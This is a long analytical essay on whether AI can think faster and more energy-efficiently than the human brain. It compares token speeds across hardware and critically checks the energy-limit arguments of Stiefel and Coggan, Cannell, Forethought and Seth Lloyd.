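The commenter Max H defended the comparison between transistors and neurons by comparing how much heat chips and brains give off. A high-end chip gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if it is a millimetre thick. The brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, a hundred-thousandth as much. Max H later put the difference at about 10,000 times. Engineers usually use extra power to raise a chip's clock speed. Evolution was limited to about 20 watts, so on this view the brain had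 to run far more slowly than physics requires. Once chips can run the brain's algorithms, or equally good ones, they should soon run them much faster.

This is a good reason to think that machines can be faster than brains, but it doesn't show by how much. Chips may need more energy than a brain for the same thinking. An H100 uses 700 watts to supply the computing power that Erdil attributes to a 20-watt brain, which would reduce the estimated speed advantage by a factor of 35. Computers also need cables, circuit boards and cooling, so the difference would be much smaller if you counted the whole machine's volume. And chips give off so much heat partly because they switch so often, which means the argument gives little independent support to the figure of 10,000.

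The dispute started again in September 2025, when the book came out. One critic called the passage about transistors an "egregious error" and another called it "utterly false." The alignment researcher Max Harms asked what was wrong with it. Harms thought moving information was probably a greater bottleneck than switching, but signals travel at about 100 metres per second in fast nerves and at over half the speed of light in wires. Max H repeated the argument about power, and the critic who had said "utterly false" withdrew the objection.

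Other critics kept their objections. One thought that a spike takes well over 1,000 transistor operations, perhaps billions. After Max H explained that the 1,000 referred to steps in series, this critic accepted that AI might have a much higher top speed than people, but doubted that this would let it outwit human society. Another calculated that an H100 needs a million clock cycles to imitate one round of spikes among 7,000 neurons. This critic counted the operations for multiplying two matrices, when the task only requires multiplying a matrix by a vector, and so overstated the arithmetic about 7,000-fold.

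The phrase "modern hardware" was part of the problem. The claim could be true if the phrase means modern transistors, in whatever arrangement someone might build, but it is false if it means the chips and models that people use. Harms hadn't considered that readers might take it the second way.

An engineer who works on AI chips described an arrangement that might be suitable, with a separate multiplier for every weight. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. The engineer thought this could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the clock could tick only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer then suggested spreading the multipliers over thousands of chips,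 so that most signals would travel only a short way, but nobody has built either version.

### How fast AI runs in late 2026

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second is still close to the speed of some ordinary services. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that produces up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. The standard speed is therefore about 54 tokens per second.

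The fast version runs on chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, while other manufacturers cut a wafer into many chips. In May 2026 Cerebras reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* puts this at nearly seven times the speed of cloud services that use GPUs, the general-purpose chips behind most AI. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives speeds of 1,000 to over 2,000 tokens per second for models such as Kimi K3, which has three trillion weights. The newest Cerebras system exceeds 4,400 tokens per second on the much smaller GPT-OSS-120B, according to *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots* (Nakamura, 2026).

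The table compares these speeds with human typing and reading. It uses Erdil's estimates that 50 tokens are about 20 words and that a fast typist writes one word per second, and Steinhardt's estimate that a person reads a word in 250 milliseconds.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of typing speed | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 20 | 5 |
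| Kimi K2.6, GPUs | about 140 | 60 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | up to 750 | 300 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 390 | 100 |
| Kimi K3, Cerebras | 1,000 to 2,000 | 400 to 800 | 100 to 200 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Cerebras | 4,400 | 1,800 | 440 |

Kimi K3 is a good test of Erdil's calculation, because its 93 layers are close to the 100 he assumed. With two multiplications per layer, each taking 100 microseconds, it should produce about 54 tokens per second, but it runs about 20 to 40 times as fast.

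The calculation's 100-microsecond figure no longer holds. It assumed an A100 was being used efficiently, and even in 2024 that was partly a matter of cost. With Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second but leaves most of the chip idle. Steinhardt had similarly calculated in 2022 that splitting each multiplication across hundreds of A100s would reduce its time to 4 or 5 microseconds, and the time for a whole token to about 0.7 milliseconds.

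But chips that share a calculation also have to exchange results, and this takes longer as their number grows. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the problem like this:

time per token = time to pass results between chips + time to read the weights from memory

For a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, on chips that read two terabytes per second, his formula gives these times:

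| Chips | Passing results (milliseconds) | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 17.5 | 55 |
| 36 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 194 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 155 |

Beyond about 36 chips, adding more slows the model down. Connecting the chips differently would help somewhat. Services using Nvidia chips had already reached about 150 tokens per second with a model of this size in 2024.

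Cerebras' design reduces both delays. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, so it doesn't keep fetching weights from elsewhere. In the newest system, a signal takes two microseconds to get from one wafer to the next.

Erdil was right that the steps must happen one after another and that clock speed is a poor guide to how long they take. Kimi K3 still needs 0.5 to 1 millisecond per token, during which a clock running at a billion ticks per second ticks 500,000 to a million times. He also pointed out that better models tend to be slower, since they are usually larger. This is still true, but the fast models are getting better. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that OpenAI needed a smaller model to exceed 1,000 tokens per second in February 2026. Six months later, the company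 offered its most intelligent model at 750 tokens per second. Fast models are also becoming more energy-efficient. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed when GPUs process the prompt and wafers generate the answer.

### From faster tokens to faster work

Switching speed supports the claim that a machine could take steps of thought much faster than a brain, but you can't infer from it how many steps a problem needs. If an AI writes 300 times faster than a person but needs 300 times as many words to find the answer, it takes just as long to find it.

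Time taken on whole tasks is a better measure. Er compared the standard and fast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work. The fast version writes up to 14 times as many tokens per second, but it finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, explains how this can happen:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here s is the speedup of the part that gets faster, and w is the share of the original time spent on everything else, such as running programs. With s at 14 and an overall speedup of 5.6, w is about 12%. Even if the model produced tokens instantly, it would finish less than nine times as fast as the standard version unless the other 12% also got faster.

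These tests compare AI with AI. When AI is compared with people, the results depend on the task. One commenter on Erdil's essay suggested comparing speeds on the hardest tasks that both can do, and judged that language models were already 10 to 100 times faster on those in 2024. But AI can also match people while being slower. Erdil gives the example of chess programs from 1997, which needed far more time to play as well as the best humans when run on a home computer. AxiomProver also needed more than the allotted time for four of its Putnam problems.

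Work in the physical world limits the advantage much more. Another commenter imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than people designing a better engine. It can do a decade of human design work in minutes, but then needs a month to make 1,000 candidate engines and another month to test them. If it needs ten rounds of this, the project takes 20 months instead of a century, so it finishes 60 times as fast. Making the AI think even faster would save less than an hour.

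A fast thinker might avoid some of this waiting. Another participant suggested that it would write much better simulations, choose its experiments carefully and work on things that are quick to test, such as small biological systems. The reply was that existing data are too patchy for such simulations, so it would have to do slow experiments first. It could still save a lot of time by needing fewer of them. With three rounds instead of ten, the engine would take six months, 200 times as fast as people, but that improvement would come from better judgement, not faster thinking.

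Programming involves waiting too. Nakamura describes how Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, tracked down a bug with an AI's help. The fix was a single line, but finding it took 24 test patches and 18 restarts, and generating tokens faster would not have shortened the restarts. However, OpenAI expects its researchers to run several rounds of experiments in a working day, where they used to leave a batch running overnight.

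Speed matters most when there is nothing to wait for and an opponent is trying to act first. The essayist Gwern (2025), in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, gives the example of financial trading, where a trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades. A 300-fold lead in writing speed could also matter in a cyberattack, where a defender may have to read the logs and prepare a fix while the attacker is still at work.

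## Energy arguments that superintelligence cannot be built or will stay near the brain's level

Faster thinking and bigger models usually take more power, so some people have argued that the supply of energy will stop AI from going far beyond us. Stiefel and Coggan think that a superintelligence would need more electricity than any country can generate. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks the brain already uses energy about as efficiently as a practical computer can, which would leave AI little room to improve after it catches up. Both arguments start from the brain's low power consumption, estimated at about 10 to 20 watts.

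### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan multiply four quantities:

power needed = power per brain × relative inefficiency of chips × number of people to outdo × degree of superiority

They take 12 watts for the brain and estimate that chips need 2.7 × 10^13 times as much power to do the same computation. For the number of people they use eight billion, the population of the world, because humanity's achievements are collective. The degree of superiority is 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, and people often say that a superintelligence would be to us what we are to apes. This gives:

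12 watts × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.78 × 10^24 watts

That is about 2% of the sun's total output. Stiefel and Coggan also give a more optimistic figure, for a machine that only has to outdo one person:

12 watts × (2.7 × 10^13) × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 watts

In February 2022 the United States could generate about 1.2 × 10^12 watts, so even this machine would need about 800 times the country's capacity. (The paper rounds this to a thousand.)

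The comparison with chimpanzees fits badly with the multiplication by eight billion. A brain three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with some reorganisation, lets a person design a bridge, which no number of chimpanzees could do together. By the same reasoning, a machine with three times the computation of one person might do things that no number of people could. Stiefel and Coggan also say that a group's output doesn't grow in proportion to its size. The one-person figure is therefore a better test of their argument, and it depends almost entirely on how inefficient chips are.

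### Where the inefficiency factor comes from

Stiefel and Coggan take the factor from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. One of its simulations covered 10 million neurons of mouse cortex. It drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. A whole mouse brain has about ten times as many neurons, and a human brain has about a thousand times as many as a mouse. Scaling up in proportion gives 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. The factor should then be:

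2.7 × 10^9 watts ÷ 12 watts = 2.25 × 10^8

But the paper gives 9 × 10^8, which is four times as high. It then multiplies by 30,000 to allow for the slowness of the simulation. With the right starting figure, this gives:

2.25 × 10^8 × 30,000 = 6.75 × 10^12

The paper has 2.7 × 10^13, so the error carries through. Another number in the same paper supports the lower result. It puts the energy for simulating one second of human thought at 7.7 × 10^13 joules, and a 12-watt brain uses 12 joules in a second, which makes the ratio about 6.4 × 10^12. (You get the published 9 × 10^8 if you divide by 3 watts instead of 12, but the paper doesn't say where it comes from.)

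The correction reduces the one-person figure to about 2.4 × 10^14 watts. That is still 200 times American generating capacity, so the factor-of-four error hardly matters to the argument. However, Stiefel and Coggan also consider a program that does the brain's job without copying its biology precisely, and they allow that it might be a thousand times more efficient. They say this would reduce the problem but not solve it. But in the one-person case, a country could then supply the power. The corrected figure would fall to 2.4 × 10^11 watts, a fifth of American capacity, and even the uncorrected figure would fall to about 80% of capacity.

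### Does equal ability need equal complexity?

Stiefel and Coggan's arithmetic matters much less than their assumption that a machine can equal human intelligence only by doing computations as complex as the brain's, at the same rate. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same amount of work whether an ox or a car does it.

Stiefel and Coggan measure the electricity that a supercomputer uses to simulate brain tissue, not the work of thinking. Physicists can define the work of pulling a cart without mentioning oxen, but nobody has a similar definition for thinking. Using the simulation's electricity use to estimate how much energy an AI needs is like estimating a car's fuel use from the electricity needed to simulate every muscle cell in an ox.

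The simulation they chose is also an extreme case. Scaled up to a human brain running at normal speed, it would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's comparison of neuron models has only one entry that high, for the most detailed kind, and his own tentative figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is about 400 million times lower. Stiefel and Coggan think the simulation is, if anything, too simple, because it leaves out much of the chemistry inside cells and how synapses change. Those details may well matter for a faithful copy of a brain, but they affect the energy needs of AI only if nothing simpler can produce the same abilities.

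The claim has become milder over time. An early draft by Stiefel and Coggan called energy use a "hard limit" that will prevent superintelligence, while the published version calls it a "significant if not insurmountable barrier". Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, describe the equation as an estimate of the energy needed to mimic the human brain, given what we know of the brain's computations. This description is much more defensible. They use the equation to argue for more research on brain-inspired hardware and software, which could be worthwhile even if the equation has no bearing on superintelligence.

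### The energy AI uses for work that people also do

If equal ability needed equal complexity, an AI that matched people at a demanding task should use trillions of times as much energy as a brain. Language is a good test, since AI systems and people both do a lot of their work in words.

In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) calculates that a person speaking at a typical rate of about 200 words per minute, with a 20-watt brain, uses 6 joules per word. In public measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, he found that the models used less energy per word. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a wider range from Epoch AI, 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token. At Olin-Ammentorp's rate of two tokens per word, that is 0.7 to 14 joules per word, so some models use more energy than a speaker's brain and some use less.

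Models that reason at length before answering use more energy. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) puts a 500-token exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 0.3 watt-hours, and a long prompt to the company's reasoning model o3, at its highest setting, at over 33 watt-hours. The table converts all of these figures into the time a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

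| Task | Energy | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|
| A person speaks one word | 6 joules | 0.3 seconds |
| A language model writes one word | 0.7 to 14 joules | 0.04 to 0.7 seconds |
| GPT-4o handles a 500-token exchange | 0.3 watt-hours | 54 seconds |
| o3 answers a long prompt | over 33 watt-hours | over 1.6 hours |
| Stiefel and Coggan's scaled-up simulation thinks for one second | 7.7 × 10^13 joules | about 120,000 years |

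A model writing at 54 tokens per second, the speed of an ordinary service, draws between 19 and 390 watts per user by Epoch AI's range, or about one to twenty times the power a brain uses.

These figures flatter AI in several ways. Handling many users' requests together saves energy as well as time, and Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect with a simple formula:

energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) ÷ b

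Here b is the number of requests the chip handles at once, m is the energy that each request adds, and k is the energy for loading the weights. A chip with one user uses all of k for every token. A brain runs on 20 watts without splitting that energy among several users.

Training takes energy too. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human body running at 100 watts uses about as much energy in 25 years as training a model with 10 billion weights, and the largest models take far more. But one trained model can serve millions of people. *Photons = Tokens* cites estimates that running models accounted for 60% to 70% of AI's electricity in 2024, so counting all the other electricity, including training, would raise the energy per word by only about 40% to 70%.

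The energy an AI uses per word can understate what a finished piece of work takes, because the AI may make many failed attempts before its final answer. For the hardest work, we can still put an upper limit on the power used without measuring it. All the world's AI systems together run on a small fraction of the electricity that the United States can generate, so the model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis did too. According to the equation, outdoing one person takes 800 times the country's entire generating capacity.

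Stiefel and Coggan could reply that proofs and essays are limited domains. They wrote in 2023 that even building a footpath took more computation than any AI could manage. AI may still lack some important abilities, such as learning on the job, but for the equation to hold, those abilities would have to take trillions of times as much energy as the ones AI already has. There is no such difference in people. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) points out that the brain uses about 20 watts whether a person is resting or thinking hard.

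### Cannell's argument that the brain leaves little room

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell considers how fast AI could improve after it matches people. If the brain is six orders of magnitude below the practical limits of energy efficiency, chips could still improve by that much after AI reaches human level. At 2022 rates of improvement this would take about two decades, and AI that designed better chips might do it much faster. If the brain is near the limits, matching it will use up most of the available gains, and progress afterwards should be slower. Cannell was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

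Cannell's reasoning begins with the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. He points out that this minimum applies only to a bit that comes out wrong half the time or takes forever to switch. By his figures, an error rate of 1% requires about five times the minimum, and an error rate of one in 10^25 requires about 50 times. A chip with ten billion fast transistors needs the lower error rate to run for weeks without a mistake.

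Cannell then applies this to wires, which use much of the energy in both chips and brains. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies the bit to the next one, which uses as much energy as a reliable erasure. In this model, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), or 10 if the wire uses a lower voltage and corrects its errors. Real chips use about that much. For all the brain's wiring, carrying an average of 10 bits per second, the model gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

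Synapses add a similar amount. Cannell thinks a typical synapse does something like multiplying an incoming signal by a weight. Doing this with 8-bit precision using noisy electrical charges takes about 100,000 charged particles, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. He estimates that the brain runs on about 10 watts, so he concludes it is within roughly an order of magnitude of the best that any conventional computer of its size could do.

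Cannell regards the brain's slowness as a sensible way to save energy. The power a circuit uses rises in proportion to how often it switches. A machine equivalent to the brain would use 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. At 10 megawatts, a machine the size of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

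A designer with a fixed power supply can therefore have a large, slow memory or a small, fast one, and Cannell thinks the large one is more useful for intelligence. He estimates a single 2021 GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. With a thousand GPUs you could fit the network in memory and run a thousand copies of it, but you couldn't run one copy a thousand times faster. Current chips show a similar trade-off. In the measurements Olin-Ammentorp uses, handling more requests at once reduces the energy per token, up to a point, but makes each user wait longer.

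None of this implies that AI must stop at the human level. Cannell expected each of those thousand copies to use a kilowatt or less, and thought the world could run billions of them without a dramatic increase in power production. Stiefel and Coggan's factor implies that a machine equal to one person would need 3.2 × 10^14 watts, about 300 billion times Cannell's upper figure, even though both arguments start from the efficiency of the brain.

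### Checking the physics

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's analysis but couldn't judge the physics, so in 2023 he offered a prize for examining it. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* and the related discussions drew more than a hundred detailed comments, and much of the criticism was about wires.

Erdil suggested looking for a real cable that used less energy than Cannell's minimum, and a commenter called spxtr found one. Over a hundred metres, a rigid coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat. In theory it can carry 160 billion bits per second, so it loses less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Cannell replied that his minimum was for wires packed as densely as possible, and that a thick cable saves energy by taking up more space. He also thought that evolution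 and engineers had arrived at similar trade-offs between size and energy, and not by coincidence.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, gives another explanation for why real chips come close to Cannell's figure in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. He argues that ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so engineers use the same voltage for the wires between them, although a signal could travel reliably along a wire at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose roughly (500 ÷ 0.7)^2, or 500,000, times as much energy as they have to. To avoid this, a chip would need tiny voltage converters or switches that work at very low voltages. Researchers have demonstrated some of these ideas in laboratories, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

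Byrnes also rejects the picture of a wire as a row of tiles. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at almost the same time, so no part of the wire copies a bit from the part before it.

The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil had raised broader objections in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Reliable erasure doesn't have to use 50 times the minimum energy either, because a computer can in principle recover most of the energy it used to store the bit. By this account, digital circuits could multiply two 8-bit numbers with less than a ten-thousandth of the energy that Cannell's noisy charges require.

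Cannell answered that he was talking about conventional computers, which throw that energy away, as brains do. Recovering it would take a reversible computer, and very few people are trying to build one. He has some expert support. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that physicists in Wolpert's field regard reversible computing as a non-starter, and that the brain's huge energy use suggests evolution has optimised it heavily. Cannell accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and that he had sometimes left out the qualifier. With the qualifier, the claim is mostly about what engineers can build, so physics gives much less assurance that it will stay true.

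Yudkowsky objected that the brain itself is wasteful. Each signal across a synapse involves about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and sends thousands of charged particles through cell membranes, and the cell then has to pump them back. He couldn't see how such a system could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on a single bit. It also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and he argued that doing this precisely with noisy parts takes many particles. Yudkowsky didn't think this explained why a synapse uses so many.

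This disagreement is mainly about how much useful computation a synapse does, which is also one of the biggest gaps in Carlsmith's estimate. The physicist Jess Riedel sides with Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) reports that Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, and that he cites biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

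In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel gave prizes to Erdil, spxtr, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes. He had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but he writes that the model of wires as tiles now "seems likely invalid". He still finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called himself a layman and chose winners for moving the debate forward, not for being right, so his verdict doesn't formally refute Cannell. But the coaxial cable and the standard theory of wires are good reasons not to treat Cannell's figure as a law of physics.

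A cleaner test would be to see whether chips overtake the brain. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain does 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he cites do fewer, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or pass the bottom of that range. If chips go on to beat the top of it by a factor of a hundred or more, it will be hard to maintain that the brain was near the practical limit. (One might still object that a synapse does more than a chip does in one operation.)

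### If the brain really is efficient

If Cannell is right about the hardware, his argument shows how much computation a machine can get from each joule, but a machine can also use more joules. A brain is limited to the energy its owner gets from food, while a data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts.

Byrnes pointed out that an AI with a person's abilities and a thousand times the brain's power consumption, or 20 kilowatts, would cost less per hour in electricity than his local minimum wage. At 10 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost two or three dollars an hour. Cannell replied that all the world's electricity, which he put at under five terawatts, could run only 250 million such machines. He agreed, however, that the supply of chips was a much tighter constraint. And 250 million machines that worked tirelessly and had the abilities of a good scientist would far outnumber the world's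 current scientists.

Cannell thinks energy is a more serious constraint on superintelligence than on the first human-level AI. In his view, a machine able to overpower humanity must be more intelligent than humanity as a whole, and so it needs computation and energy to match. Stiefel and Coggan similarly multiply by eight billion, but Cannell's figures lead to a different conclusion. At a kilowatt each, the equivalent of eight billion brains would need eight terawatts, about seven times American generating capacity. At the 10 watts that Cannell eventually expects, they would need 80 gigawatts, about 7% of that capacity.

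Efficient hardware can run inefficient algorithms, but Cannell argues that the brain's algorithms are good too. People recognise what they see within a fraction of a second. Neurons are slow, so this leaves time for only a few dozen steps from one group of neurons to the next, and it is hard to see how a network could manage with far fewer. Artificial networks trained on images also develop features like those in the visual cortex, which he takes as a sign that evolution and engineering are converging on the same good solutions.

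This is decent evidence about vision, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, but weak evidence about proving theorems or writing software. Cannell himself excludes the methods people use to discover new physics, and says the case that the brain is inefficient at multiplying large numbers is "quite strong". Brains are also too slow to recognise an image by any method that needs thousands of steps in a row, so evolution would never have found such a method, even if it used less energy overall.

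Cannell calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. He expected better algorithms to help somewhat, but not a great deal. Algorithms have improved rapidly since then. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of three every year, as Crox's comparison suggests, it falls tenfold about every two years, and so does the energy used on the same chips. Progress can't continue at that rate forever, but nobody has shown that it has to stop when AI becomes as efficient as a brain.

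### Why the limits on neurons don't apply to chips

Physics does seem to limit how much better brains could get. Neurons send signals by opening ion channels, tiny protein gates in their membranes, but heat can also open these channels at random. A thick axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes) has so many channels that the random openings average out, but in a very thin one, a single opening can set off a false spike. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) estimate that signalling breaks down below a diameter of 80 to 100 nanometres. Some axons in the cerebellum average only 200 nanometres, so evolution can't shrink the brain's wiring much further to pack in more neurons.

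Signals also have further to travel in a bigger brain. Thicker axons would speed them up, but according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. The brain already accounts for about a fifth of the body's resting energy use. Even so, Simon Laughlin says in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* that he doesn't think brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He thinks diminishing returns are more likely.

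Chips have no ion channels, and their signals travel much faster. Transistors have a similar problem with randomness, because a single misplaced atom can change how a small enough one behaves. But engineers can switch to a different design or material, while evolution has to keep working with neurons.

### Energy arguments since 2025

Some recent writers still argue from the energy efficiency of living things. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* argues that the need for sustainability may fundamentally limit the current path of AI. It notes that a human cell controls the production of thousands of proteins on a few picowatts (trillionths of a watt), enough power for only a few simple operations per second on an H100. The figure is right, but AI doesn't require chips to do a cell's work. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats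 Landauer-scale limits as conceptual reference points far beyond current hardware. It recommends comparing systems by how much they achieve per joule on the same benchmark, which is a fairer way to use the brain's 20-watt figure.

Tim Dettmers, who estimated the brain's computation at around 10^21 FLOP/s, has a stronger argument because it concerns the machines that people actually build. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues from the "physical reality of computation" that the need to move data between memory and processor will hold back progress. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Dan Fu, a computer scientist who thinks that today's hardware still has a lot of unused performance.

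Both have some evidence on their side. *Photons = Tokens* reports that clusters of GPUs achieve only 45% to 55% of their theoretical throughput. Using the rest would roughly double their output, but that equals less than a year of algorithmic progress at recent rates. Larger gains would have to come from better algorithms or new kinds of chip, such as the Cerebras wafers. The bottleneck is real, but it is much stronger evidence for slower progress than for the claim in Dettmers's title.

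Greater efficiency may not reduce the total electricity that AI uses. *Photons = Tokens* argues that cheaper tokens make so many new uses worthwhile that consumption goes up, as happened with coal after James Watt improved the steam engine. Power shortages could then slow AI companies even as each answer takes less energy. That would limit how many AI systems can run at once and how quickly companies can train larger ones, but not how capable they can become.

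The brain's advantage probably matters most for robots, as Cannell also noted. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that human synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, about 200 to 2,000 times as much as the largest AI chip in the survey. A robot that runs its own model has to carry its memory and power supply, and it can't share the work of loading the model's weights with thousands of other users. Its designers could keep the model in a data centre and control the robot by radio, but then the robot would need a good connection and have to wait for every reply.

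## Imagined computers and how much room physics leaves

Cannell asked how far conventional computers could improve. Other writers argue that AI could still advance a very long way by describing computers that nobody has built, including some that are impossible to build with any known technology. An imagined computer can support one kind of conclusion well and be worthless for another, so it helps to know what each writer is using it to show.

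Some imagined computers are meant only to show that something is possible. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a machine that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to the end. He estimated that there are about 10^120 lines, so a machine that checked a million per second would need more than 10^100 years to choose its first move. Such a machine is too slow to be useful, but it shows that perfect chess requires only calculation.

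Some people ask about the most computation that physics allows for a given amount of energy or matter. Others ask what existing AI methods would achieve on a vastly faster computer.

### The least heat for erasing a bit

Bounds usually start from the Landauer limit, which Carlsmith and Cannell both used. You can derive it from a memory that stores one bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box, with the left half for 0 and the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. (If you looked first, you would have to record what you saw, and the record would be another bit to erase.) So you let the molecule move through the whole box, then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains.

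The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. A single molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives:

work = kT × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × kT

The molecule ends with the same average energy it started with, because its temperature hasn't changed. All the work therefore leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to:

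(1.38 × 10^-23) × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit

One joule is then enough for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

A better memory design wouldn't avoid this. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. Cooling the computer doesn't help either if the heat ends up in a warm room, because even a perfect refrigerator uses as much energy to pump the heat out as the cold computer saves.

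### From erased bits to better chips

The research organisation Forethought uses this limit in a 2025 research note about how far AI could progress if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds the limit down to 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule and converts it into arithmetic. An operation on 8-bit numbers has to erase at least 8 bits, and Forethought allows a couple more for the steps in between, which makes ten:

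(3 × 10^20) ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

It estimates that current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so their energy efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The starting figure is fairly generous to current chips. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers on 700 watts, which is only 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If you allow 20 erasures per operation, the H100's efficiency is seven orders of magnitude below the limit.

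The figure of ten erasures matters more, because it describes an ideal circuit. If you use Carlsmith's figure of 512 erasures for current designs and Cannell's factor of 50 for reliability, the limit becomes:

(3 × 10^20) ÷ 50 ÷ 512 ≈ 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP per joule

That is only about a thousand times better than the chips Forethought starts from. Forethought also cites a fairly close estimate by Epoch AI, that chips of the current kind could improve about 200-fold. So physics leaves room for about six orders of magnitude of improvement, but more than half of those orders depend on circuits that work quite differently from today's. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle exceed the limit.

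The estimate also includes making more chips, as well as better ones. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote. It supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought counts as five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's light would add another nine orders of magnitude.

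### Laptops made of plasma and computers the size of planets

People have taken the same method much further. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, works out the most that one kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could compute. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the limit rises with the energy available. If all the laptop's mass (m) counts as energy, by Einstein's E = mc², the maximum is:

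2mc² ÷ πħ ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Landauer's limit doesn't rule this out, because it applies to erasing bits, not to changing them.

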